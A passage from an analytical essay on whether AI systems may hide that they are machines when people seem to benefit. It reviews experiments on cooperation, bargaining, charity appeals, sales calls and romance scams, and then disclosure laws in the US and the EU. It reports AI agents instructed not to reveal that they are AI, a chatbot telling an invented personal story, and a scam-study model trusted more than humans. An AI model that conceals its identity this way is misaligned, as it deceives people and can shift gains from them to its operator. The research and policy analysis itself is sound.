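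Labelling a bot as human rather than AI made little difference to cooperation in another group game. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one bot, with 100 tokens per player each round. Average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 5 tokens.

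Players saw only the group's total, and it made little difference whether the bot contributed everything or nothing. People can hardly reward or exploit a machine whose behaviour they can't pick out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Makovi and colleagues found a penalty even when players saw only the total. Their penalty disappeared when players were told that only one or two of the others were machines. Perhaps people contribute as usual as long as some other human shares the pot. This would fit the earlier finding that people are much more generous to a machine when a person receives its money.

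### A notice that the partner may be a machine

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Dvorak and colleagues. Players in their experiment interacted once, without talking, and ChatGPT sometimes decided for a real person. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding and 56% when they knew a human was. In a trust game, 62% trusted their partner when ChatGPT was deciding and 74% when a human was. People also behaved worse with ChatGPT in the other three games, and those who had used ChatGPT before reacted no better than the rest.

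The design may have exaggerated these gaps. People who knew about ChatGPT made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have suggested that they should treat them differently. Even so, the study is evidence that labeling a partner as AI can have a downside. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so people were less willing to cooperate with a partner that would have cooperated with them.

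However, people who were unsure whether ChatGPT had made their partner's decision behaved much as others did toward known humans, even though partners in this group handed 41% of decisions to ChatGPT. If people had cooperated less in proportion to that chance, we would expect a drop of about 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma (41% of 7), but there was no sign of one.

This suggests that an honest middle course might work. The company could tell Ines, in the kind of notice described earlier, that the other account may belong to a person or a machine. Dvorak and colleagues' players hadn't forgotten about ChatGPT, since they expected others to use it quite often. This eases the worry that such a notice might preserve cooperation only if people forgot about it. The players may have given a possible human the benefit of the doubt, which is sensible if taking advantage of a person is worse than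 being needlessly kind to a program.

Wang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They told the other half of their students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". Under this notice, the gap between human partners and cooperative agents was 6.3 points, and the gap between human partners and selfish agents was 12.5, both less than half the gap with labels. But people under the notice also broke 55% of their agreements with other humans, compared with 45% among those who knew their partners were human. Their treatment of the cooperative agents barely changed. So the notice may have narrowed the gap largely by making people less loyal to each other, although the two groups of human pairs came from different universities.

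The students could also tell, on average, whether they had been talking to humans or machines. Raters in Dvorak and colleagues' study could rarely identify ChatGPT from its decisions alone, but they usually did better than chance once they read its written reasons. A notice may therefore leave people unsure only when the machine says very little. This could change, since newer models are better at passing as human.

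A notice is honest only if it describes the situation fairly. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, the partner's decision could have come from either a human or ChatGPT. In Wang and colleagues' machine groups, every partner was a machine, and the agents' instructions included "Don't reveal that you are an AI assistant". The notice was literally true, but it encouraged people to think they might meet a human. If a fifth of the accounts in Ines's building are machines, the company should say so, and User 14 should answer truthfully if she asks. Even then, she would learn less than she would from a label. In the trust game described earlier, investors who had only a notice chose their partners less well than those who could see labels.

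### Why the results differ

Repetition alone doesn't seem to remove the penalty. It persisted through the long games of 2019 and through 20 rounds in Makovi and colleagues' groups. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played 50 rounds with a supposed human, a supposed rule-based AI and a language model, using the same points as in Ines's case. All three partners were actually GPT-4 Turbo, yet what people had been told about the partner affected most measures of cooperation. This result agrees with the earlier ones, though the sample is tiny.

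| Study | Setting | Could players talk? | Penalty for a known or supposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Georgalos | Two players, repeated | Yes | None found |
| Wang and colleagues | Two players, new partner each round | Yes | 3.8 points with fair agents (not significant), 16.9 with cooperative ones, 26.5 with selfish ones |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | Three people and one bot, repeated | No | Less than 5% of each player's tokens |
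| Makovi and colleagues | Groups of four, repeated | No | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens, but none found with rewards and punishments together |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Two players, one round | No | 7 points in the prisoner's dilemma, 12 in the trust game |
| Jiang, Yang and colleagues | Two players, repeated | No | Label affected most measures of cooperation |

Talking seems to matter more than repetition, but it isn't sufficient either. The selfish agents in China talked fluently and reached agreements in about 80% of rounds, then broke 72% of them. People had good reason to cooperate less with those agents, so most of that gap in cooperation is not prejudice. The cooperative agents kept their word, but people who cheated them faced no consequences. GPT-5.2 did well in a setting where it could both keep its promises and respond to defection in the next round.

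This pattern is a plausible reading of six different experiments, but no study varied talk, repetition and the agent's strategy together. The players also differed. Anwar and Georgalos recruited students in 2026, when talking to an AI was ordinary, while Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. Some of the penalty may have faded as people got used to AI.

### Where hiding the machine might still work

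Concealment can help most in brief encounters where the machine can't explain itself or respond later. Wang and colleagues mention that human drivers at a junction are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver. The car can't negotiate, it will probably never meet that driver again, and everyone can see which vehicle gave way. Leaving such cars unmarked might well make drivers more considerate, which would benefit the passengers. Most drivers already know that some cars drive themselves, which more or less serves as notice.

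Concealing that a purely generous agent is an AI would also protect it from people who exploit generosity. But the company can usually solve that problem by making the agent less exploitable, as it has done with User 14. Concealment also helps the agent appeal to people's sympathy, as with the invented job interview.

In Ines's building, the company can offer a label, an explanation of how User 14 plays, a record of kept promises and perhaps a small credit. Some tenants would still refuse to cooperate. A few of them may want help overcoming their distrust, and could choose not to see labels. The others have heard the facts and don't want to hold back for a machine. Concealment could still win their cooperation, but they are also the tenants most likely to refuse because of what User 14 is. As the honest methods improve, more of the extra cooperation from concealment has to come from the people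 with the strongest complaint against it.

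## Who gains when the hidden machine negotiates or asks?

Even when concealment produces cooperation that honest methods can't, the company has to show that Ines gains from it. In the worked case, her gain was assumed. It depends on how User 14 plays and on what would have happened without the concealment.

### Fifty evenings of points

The table uses the payoffs from the worked case (5, 3, 1 and 0) and gives each side's total over fifty evenings, with Ines's points first. User 14's points belong to the company.

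| How User 14 plays | Ines always holds back | Ines always takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back first, then copies her last move** | 150, 150 | 54, 49 |
| **Always holds back** | 150, 150 | 250, 0 |
| **Always takes everything** | 0, 250 | 50, 50 |

If Ines is persuaded to hold back, she gains 96 points if User 14 copies her, but loses 100 if it always holds back and 50 if it always takes everything. Holding back never earns her more on a single evening, so whether she gains overall depends on User 14's strategy, which the company chose and Ines can't see.

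Even when the machine reciprocates, "both sides gain" is a weak standard, because the usual baseline is mutual defection, at 50 points each. If User 14 takes the whole line on 33 of the fifty evenings, and Ines keeps holding back because she thinks her neighbour is having a hard winter, she gets nothing on those evenings and 3 points on each of the other 17. Her total is 51 and the company's is 216, so both sides have gained by this standard, although Ines is only one point above the baseline.

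Her gain also shrinks if we compare concealment with a labelled machine that explains itself. Suppose such a machine would have persuaded her to start holding back on the fifth evening, after four evenings on which both accounts took everything. She would then have earned 142 points (4 × 1 + 46 × 3), so concealment brings her 8 extra points rather than 100.

### Enlarging the total and dividing it

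Negotiation makes it easier to see how both sides can gain from a deal while one of them loses from the deception. Suppose Ines and User 14 bargain over who gets priority on the line in the evening and who gets it overnight. Evening priority is worth 8 points to her and 2 to the company, and overnight priority is worth 2 to her and 8 to the company. If they share a period, each gets half the points that period is worth to them. They must also split a monthly fee worth 6 points.

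| Deal | Ines | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share both periods, split the fee equally** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Ines gets evenings, company gets nights, split the fee equally** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Ines gets evenings, company gets nights, Ines pays 5 of the 6 points** | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Trading the periods raises the total from 4 to 10 because each side gives up something it values little. The fee they agree on can't change the total, because one side pays whatever the other saves.

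Now suppose that Ines would have made the trade with a labelled machine and insisted on paying half the fee. Believing she is dealing with a neighbour, she feels awkward about pressing and agrees to pay 5 points. She is better off than with no trade, and the company can truthfully say that the deal benefited both sides. But she would have traded anyway, so the false belief only moved 2 points from her to the company. If she would instead have refused to trade with a machine, the false belief produced the trade, and she gained 1 point while the company gained 5.

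Whoever runs a machine can influence how the gains from a deal are divided in ways the other side would hardly suspect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain as buyer and seller. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, not counting losses from delay. By far the strongest influence on who got those gains was how patient an agent was instructed to be, a setting that costs the deployer nothing. If Ines believes she is bargaining with a neighbour, she may allow for his stubbornness, but she won't expect a company to have chosen how stubborn he is.

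### Anger from a supposed human

*The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that a machine can win larger concessions when its identity is hidden. In one of its two experiments, participants played a phone seller negotiating price, warranty and service contract length with an animated character. The seller's best possible deal was worth 760 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100 in a lottery.

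The researchers told some participants that a person controlled the character and others that it was a computer program. It was always a program, and it made the same series of offers to everyone. Its face was either neutral throughout or angry after some of the seller's offers. The table shows by how many points sellers lowered their demands between the first and last rounds.

| | Neutral face | Angry face |
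|---|---|---|
| **Supposed human** | 101.5 | 286.7 |
| **Stated program** | 157.3 | 166.8 |

Expressing anger won the program about 185 extra points from people who thought it was human, nearly a quarter of the maximum score. It won only about 10 extra points from people who knew it was a program, which was not a significant difference. The paper's explanation is that an angry negotiator seems to have high aims, so the other side gives way to avoid getting no deal. The program didn't improve its offers in return.

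Believing the program was human did not by itself lead people to make larger concessions. When the program showed a neutral face, people conceded less if they thought it was human than if they were told it was a program. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis included only 72 people, 32 of them in the two "human" groups.

The paper's other experiment is more favourable to concealment. Eighty-four students each played twenty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a character that defected once and then copied the student's previous move each round. One version of the character smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the student, while the other swapped these expressions.

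Students cooperated in 73% of rounds with a friendly partner presented as human and 64% with a friendly partner presented as a program. With unfriendly partners, they cooperated in 55% and 54% of rounds. Friendliness significantly increased cooperation only when the partner was presented as human. De Melo and colleagues say that the students earned more when the researchers deceived them about their partner. This is plausible, because a student who always cooperated with this partner would earn 114 points, while one who always defected would earn 60. But the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference between 73% and 64%.

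In the same laboratory, mistaking a machine for a human probably helped people in a repeated dilemma and made them lose points in a negotiation. A company can't use the evidence from the dilemma to justify haggling through a hidden machine.

A larger study partly supports the negotiation result. Kim, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding Partner Type in Human-Agent Negotiation using functional MRI*, analysed 329 people who played restaurant owners bargaining for scarce fruit. Their partner was a program, introduced as either a program or another player. It looked angry or neutral and made tough or soft offers. With the tough partner, the label significantly changed how anger affected concessions (*p* = 0.031), but that test alone doesn't show that the supposed human gained by it. Everyone received a flat dollar, so conceding cost them no money.

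The researchers then scanned the brains of 20 people while they considered offers. A classifier used their brain activity to predict whether they thought they faced a human or a program. It was right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The informative areas included part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people reason about what others think. People may therefore have read intentions into anger they thought came from a human, but not into anger they thought came from a program.

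These programs were much cruder than current ones. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether people respond to an AI's warmth or dominance as they would to a person's.

### Are people more candid with a supposed human?

To find the trade in the example, Ines has to tell User 14 that she cares more about evenings than nights. This candour helps both sides increase their combined gain, but it also shows the other side how much she would give up to get what she wants. If people are more open with someone they believe is human, hiding the machine could lead to better deals and also help the company take more of the gain.

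*Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025) reports little sign of such openness. The study analysed 82 Americans who bargained over items such as antique lamps and cuckoo clocks. Their opponent followed a script, but some participants thought it was a human and others thought it was an AI. Participants could also choose whether to let the opponent see their facial expressions through a webcam, although the software never sent any.

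What people believed about the opponent had no significant effect on whether they lied, how well they scored or whether they shared the webcam, though the sample could have missed a moderate effect. Those who thought they faced a human did report feeling more emotionally engaged (3.38 against 2.96). Of those who kept their faces hidden, 39.3% lied, compared with 16.7% of those who shared the webcam, and the hidden group also scored higher. But people who already planned to bluff may have been more likely to keep the camera off, so this doesn't show that hiding one's face causes lying.

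### A larger concession or a fairer share?

A company could reply that it hides its machine to avoid a penalty, not to gain an advantage. People do seem to give AI systems worse terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third, and the points lost value over time. Players saw each opponent labelled human or AI, but all of them were people, so the label couldn't reflect any difference in skill.

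In groups with both labels, players labelled as AIs earned about 18% less than those labelled as humans (£0.73 a round against £0.88). They were slightly more likely to end up outside a deal, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person (£0.15) as when they described it as independent (£0.16). This differs from the earlier finding that people share much more with a machine if a person gets its money. Perhaps people competing for a share think less about who their opponent is acting for.

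These figures suggest that someone could gain by secretly sending a machine to bargain, mostly at the other players' expense. Average earnings were similar in groups where every player was labeled human (£0.81) and groups where every player was labeled AI (£0.77), so the label seems to affect how the money is divided more than the total.

The same seems to be true when only two sides bargain. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers, and each delay reduced what they could earn. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. They didn't reach agreement any sooner with humans, and 8% of human pairs never agreed, compared with 2% of human–AI pairs. Posing as human might have won the AI a few points, but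 nothing suggests it would have increased their combined earnings.

The company can still argue that an equal split is fair, that people were offering the AI even less than they offered one another, and that hiding the AI would bring the division closer to half. This is a better defence than any for the angry face, which got people to lower their demands without offering them anything more. But it no longer appeals to mutual benefit. The company would be saying that people ought to give its machine more, and that it may deceive them into doing so.

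Disclosure could also tell people who gets the money. Fu and colleagues found that people accepted 86% of offers below half when the AI's points went to nobody, and 98% when the instructions implied, without stating, that the points might count toward another participant's pay. This information had no significant effect on what people offered the AI. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people mostly treated algorithms and humans alike, but gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

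### Asking for a donation

Mutual benefit is harder to claim when a machine asks for a donation. The donor gives up money, and it helps someone else. She may be glad she gave, but the case for persuading her rests mainly on the good the charity does.

A well-known early experiment seems to show that people give more if they think a human is asking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, 2020) had 790 online workers talk with a chatbot that asked them to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. The researchers randomly named the chatbot "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". They also varied whether it first asked about the charity, asked personal questions (such as whether the participant had children), did both or did neither. About 45% of participants donated.

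People who thought Jessie was human had odds of donating about one and a half times as high as those who thought it was a bot. Personal questions also worked better on them. But the researchers had randomised whether Jessie's name carried a "(bot)" label, not what people believed, and the label hardly affected belief. After the conversation, 36.1% of those who had seen the label said they thought Jessie was human, compared with 34.3% of those who hadn't.

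Something else may therefore explain why belief and donation went together. A trusting person may be more inclined both to give and to take a chatbot for human. A smooth conversation could have the same two effects, and someone who had just donated might prefer to think a person had asked. When Shi and colleagues looked only at participants who believed the name they saw, the "(bot)" label did reduce donations. But dropping people according to what they came to believe undoes the randomisation, so something other than the label may explain this result too.

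People who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least generous. Concealment may therefore backfire when people see through it, though people weren't randomly assigned to this group. The label also didn't make the chatbot honest in other ways. Its messages came partly from earlier conversations between people, and in one published exchange it mentioned raising "my kids", which is an invented personal story whatever name appears above it.

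Later work gives charities less reason to pass a chatbot off as human. Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, randomly assigned 76 people to a charity chatbot with or without humanlike features. The features made the chatbot seem more human but did not make people more willing to donate. Giving it a name and a personal narrative lowered people's opinion of it, and participants preferred a plain chatbot that used logical arguments. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, and the study measured willingness to donate, not actual donations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in donation appeals, with different amounts of personalisation. Charities have less need to invent a human sender if a machine can already write a better appeal.

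### Making a sale

The largest reported loss from disclosing that a caller is a machine comes from a field experiment in sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the calls were about renewing loans, and the customers belonged to a financial services company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

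About eighty of every hundred sales the hidden chatbot made would not have happened if customers had been told early on that it was a machine. If we take the customers' choices at face value, most buyers did not want to buy from a machine. But customers who knew were also curt and had much shorter calls, because they thought the chatbot knew less and cared less. Some may have turned down a loan they would have wanted if they had heard more about it.

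The experiment doesn't show which customers gained, because purchases measure the company's success. Renewing a loan may save one customer from a worse lender and leave another paying interest she could have avoided. Luo and colleagues suggest disclosing the chatbot's identity later, which reduced the loss of sales. Customers would at least learn the truth, but only after the chatbot had used their false belief to hold their attention.

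The 80% figure now looks like a poor guide to the effect of disclosure in general. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced drivers' responses by about 11%. A driver who responds may get paid work, so it is easier to believe that both sides gain here than in the sale of a loan. The difference between the tasks may also explain much of the gap between 11% and 80%.

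An openly labelled machine can sell as well as people. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company, which introduced itself to website visitors as an AI shopping assistant. On twenty sites that also had human staff, 11.26% of visitors who talked with Javo then bought or booked something, compared with 11.20% of those who talked with a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. Returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance, which is better evidence than sales figures that buyers got something they wanted.

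These visitors had come to a shop's website, whereas Luo and colleagues' customers received an unexpected call. Tannenbaum also didn't test an unlabelled Javo, which might have sold more. The result shows only that a seller can be open about its AI and still match its human staff. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, similarly recommends disclosing the AI before the conversation and then making it sociable, with humour and emojis. In the charity experiment, however, humanlike touches put people off, so the right manner probably depends on what the machine is asking for.

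Machines aren't always as persuasive as people. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. The comparison doesn't separate any effect of the caller's identity from differences in how well the caller performed, so we can't infer from it what hiding an AI would achieve.

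At the other extreme, only the operator gains. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which criminals build a romantic or friendly relationship before asking for money. Over seven days, participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. They trusted the model significantly more than the human, and significantly more of them complied with its request (46%) than with the human's. Some had moments of doubt, usually because the model seemed to know too much. When the researchers later told participants that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 correctly identified which one, but they had already decided whether to do what it asked.

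## What disclosure rules require and whether they allow exceptions

Disclosure rules are meant to tell people that they are dealing with a machine while they can still act on the information. Some apply only when somebody is selling something or seeking votes, while others apply whenever a machine deals with a person. None of the rules below exempts a company because the person it misled ended up better off.

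### A red flag for machines

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposes a law for AI modeled on an 1865 British law that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh named the proposal after Alan Turing, whose test is about machines passing as human. It would require designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. A system would also have to identify itself at the start of every interaction, even with another machine. For example, Walsh thinks a bot you send to buy a car should know whether the dealer is a person or a program.

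Walsh thought Apple's Siri came close to breaking such a law. When asked whether it was a computer, Siri answered, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Walsh thought an evasive answer from a machine on millions of phones set a dangerous precedent, even though hardly anyone mistook Siri for a human in 2015.

In some of Walsh's examples, disclosure helps everyone. A driver who knows that an approaching car drives itself can expect it to stop at a red light. In fog, she can follow such a car more closely, because its radar can detect obstacles that a human driver would miss. The opposite argument, discussed earlier, is that self-driving cars might do better unmarked because human drivers are less willing to give way to them. Both could be true, in which case a label would make the cars more predictable but also easier to take advantage of.

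Walsh concedes that pretending to be human can sometimes do good. It might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, make robots better carers and companions for elderly people. But he thinks there are more reasons against it, and his proposed law makes no exceptions for these cases. He thinks society might repeal the law once AI systems are common, as Britain dropped its red flags in 1896. He also admits that the 1865 law restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from this. A disclosure law could similarly protect human sellers from competition as much as it protected their customers.

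The idea became less hypothetical in May 2018, when Google released Duplex, the telephone assistant that says "um" and "ah". *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) points out that a receptionist taking a booking from Duplex was unlikely to know it was a machine unless Google said so. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) used Duplex to illustrate Walsh's concern, because people expect different things of a system if they believe it is a person.

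Google Duplex is a good test of whether mutual benefit excuses concealment, because both the customer and the restaurant benefit from the booking. If the call was still objectionable, the reason must be the receptionist's false belief that the caller was human, or the effect of that deception on trust in later callers. Google could have left out the "ums" or begun the call with one sentence saying that the caller was an AI.

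### Free speech and anonymity

Lamo and Calo are sceptical of a law requiring every bot that interacts socially online to identify itself. They accept that such a law would not be censorship in the usual sense, because the bot could still say anything. But it would force the person behind the bot to make a statement, and under the US Constitution's protection of free speech, the government needs a significant reason to do that and a rule that closely fits the reason.

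Disclosure rules are easiest to justify for commercial bots. US authorities already require companies to print the manufacturer's name on packages and celebrities to disclose when a company pays them to praise its products, and labeling a sales bot is much the same. Elections may also provide a strong enough reason to require disclosure. Lamo and Calo find it hard to think of a reason that would cover all bots, including those made as art or satire, where not knowing who is speaking may be part of the work.

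Critics of disclosure rules also worry about people who don't use bots. If a reader accuses an anonymous political writer of being an unlabelled bot, the simplest way for the writer to prove otherwise is to reveal their identity. Once bots are labelled, a platform or a foreign government can also easily block them all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that bots are hard to identify, so a carelessly written law could silence the people it was meant to protect.

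These objections are serious on a forum like r/changemyview, where a survivor of abuse might have to give up her anonymity to show that she isn't one of the fakes. They hardly apply to Ines's building, because the company knows which accounts it runs and can label User 14 without asking any tenant to prove they are human. Its messages about backup traffic are also clearly not satire.

### American laws

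California's bot law began as a nearly general duty to disclose bots. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), the March 2018 version would have made it unlawful to use an undisclosed bot to communicate online with people in California with intent to mislead them. Lamo and Calo report that the State Assembly then narrowed the bill to commerce and elections.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), took effect in July 2019. Someone breaks this law only if all of the following are true:

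1. They use a bot, meaning an online account that is wholly or substantially automated, to communicate with another person in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

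Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot removes the liability.

Suppose User 14 says nothing about itself and sends Ines the sound argument for holding back. The company probably hasn't broken the law. It may well intend to mislead her about what User 14 is, but the argument is true, and holding back is neither a purchase nor a vote. The law also covers only "public-facing" sites and apps, which a tenants' app may not be. The company probably would have broken the law if User 14 had used the invented job interview to sell her extra capacity through a public website.

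The third condition makes the law narrow even for sales. A bot that poses as a human but describes a loan accurately might not be covered, unless a court decided that the pose was itself deception about the content. Schwartz (2019), writing for lawyers, expected the law to leave public-service bots largely unaffected. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, recommends widening the law's commercial part, which would also make the law look less like an attack on political speech.

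The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have replaced these conditions with a duty that applied regardless of the user's motive. Anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could take for human would have had to make sure the bot disclosed what it was in its first communication, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead anyone about its identity. Each violation could have cost $1,000. A committee held the bill back in August 2025, and it did not become law.

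Utah instead makes the duty to disclose depend mainly on whether the person asks. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose that use if someone clearly and unambiguously asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. The law's definition of generative AI excludes scripted programs, so a bot like S#, which picked messages from a fixed list, might not be covered.

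If sharing a line counts as part of a consumer transaction, Utah's rule would forbid User 14 to deny being a machine but let it stay silent. This helps tenants who are already suspicious, but Ines has no doubts and so no reason to ask. The more convincing User 14 is, the less the rule protects her. Utah does close a gap that was a problem for some theories of manipulation, because a company can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that the AI made the unlawful statement.

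Maine has a stricter rule for business. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade and commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. The rule applies whatever the company intends and even if the chatbot's other statements are true. If managing a paying customer's internet line counts as trade and commerce, the company would break this law by leaving User 14 unlabelled, however much Ines gained. The consumer group Public Citizen proposes a model law that would explicitly apply "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled, deceived, or damaged".

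Many newer state laws concern chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the rest were due in 2027, although *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* dates Connecticut's to October 2026. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is an AI, while California requires such reminders only for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Starting in January 2027, New York will also bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

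User 14 is unlikely to count as a companion. Washington's law, for example, covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship" and excludes those used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Stricter rules for companions make sense because people tell them secrets and may come to depend on them. But Ines, who doesn't know User 14 is an AI, gets less protection than people who choose an AI companion and usually know what it is.

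### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means in practice, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute about the Act.

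The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the company built User 14 for its own use, the company has the duty to disclose. If it bought a finished product, the supplier has that duty and must build the disclosure into the design.

An interaction can consist of actions as well as words, so User 14 might be covered even if it only responded to Ines's moves and never sent a message. A program that only played tit for tat may be too simple to count as AI, but a learning program like S++ probably would count. The Commission also expects AI agents that negotiate or make bookings to disclose whom they act for. That disclosure would correct the common assumption that nobody receives a machine's earnings.

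The main exception applies when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this narrowly, requiring that there be almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot whose replies people might attribute to a human doesn't. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, so a company can't rely on the argument that Ines should by now suspect any stranger online of being a machine.

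One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companionship. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. The guidelines don't rule out a human name or voice, but these make a clear label more necessary, and "your assistant" is too vague. So the company could call User 14 "Sam" if it also clearly labeled Sam as an AI.

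Neither a clause in the terms and conditions nor a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" counts as disclosure. This probably rules out the notice we considered earlier, which would tell Ines only that the other account may belong to a person or a machine. It wouldn't help the company if people agreed in advance not to be told which accounts are machines, because Article 50 has no exception for consent.

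The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, delayed several other deadlines but not this one. Providers of existing systems got extra time, until 2 December, only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

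The table compares how the rules would apply to User 14, assuming that User 14 counts as a bot or AI system under each rule and that Ines gains from holding back.

| Rule | What the duty depends on | User 14 stays silent | User 14 says it is human when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walsh's proposal** | Any interaction | Breach | Breach |
| **California, current law** | Deception to promote a sale or influence a vote | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
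| **California, failed 2025 bill** | Any communication by a bot that could pass as human | Breach | Breach |
| **Utah** | A clear question in a consumer transaction | No breach | Breach if this is a consumer transaction |
| **Maine** | Trade and commerce that may mislead a reasonable consumer | Breach if this is trade and commerce | Breach if this is trade and commerce |
| **EU, Article 50** | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Breach | Breach |

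California's current law gives the oddest result, since it probably doesn't forbid even an outright lie to Ines about what User 14 is. Laws on fraud or unfair business practices might forbid it.

### Should beneficial concealment be exempt?

Unlike Dennett's proposed ban, a duty to disclose with no exceptions would let the company keep using User 14. But it would prevent any cooperation that people give only when they don't know they're dealing with a machine, so someone might propose an exception for machines that leave people better off.

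Someone has to judge the benefit. Ines can't, because asking her would reveal that she is dealing with a machine. The company has the data, but it also has an interest in the answer and would choose whichever baseline made her gain look largest.

An independent body could decide whether to allow an exception, much as an ethics committee approves an experiment. It would probably have to rely on averages, which can hide losses. Suppose that 80 tenants each gain 10 points from unlabelled machines, while 20 tenants, whose machines exploit them, each lose 20. The average tenant gains 4 points, so the policy looks beneficial, but a fifth of the tenants are worse off and don't know why. The body could insist that nobody loses, but then it would have to monitor every account. It would also have to decide whether points are all that matter, since some tenants may not want to rearrange an evening for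 a machine even if they gain points by doing so.

An exception would also make abuse harder to prove. Under a duty to disclose without exceptions, an inspector only has to show that a machine was unlabelled. If beneficial uses are exempt, the inspector must also work out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose inspectors find one hidden machine in twenty and fine its operator $2,500, the most that Utah allows for a violation. The expected fine for hiding a machine is $125. If half of the operators who are caught avoid the fine by successfully claiming that their machine did some good, the expected fine falls to $62.50, and the operators who avoid it may not be the ones who treat people best.

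A disclosure duty without exceptions isn't easy to enforce either. Inspectors still have to find the machines, and scammers will ignore the rule. The rule could even help scammers, because people who get used to labels may assume that anything without one is human. But this problem would be worse if the law also allowed some unlabelled accounts to be machines.

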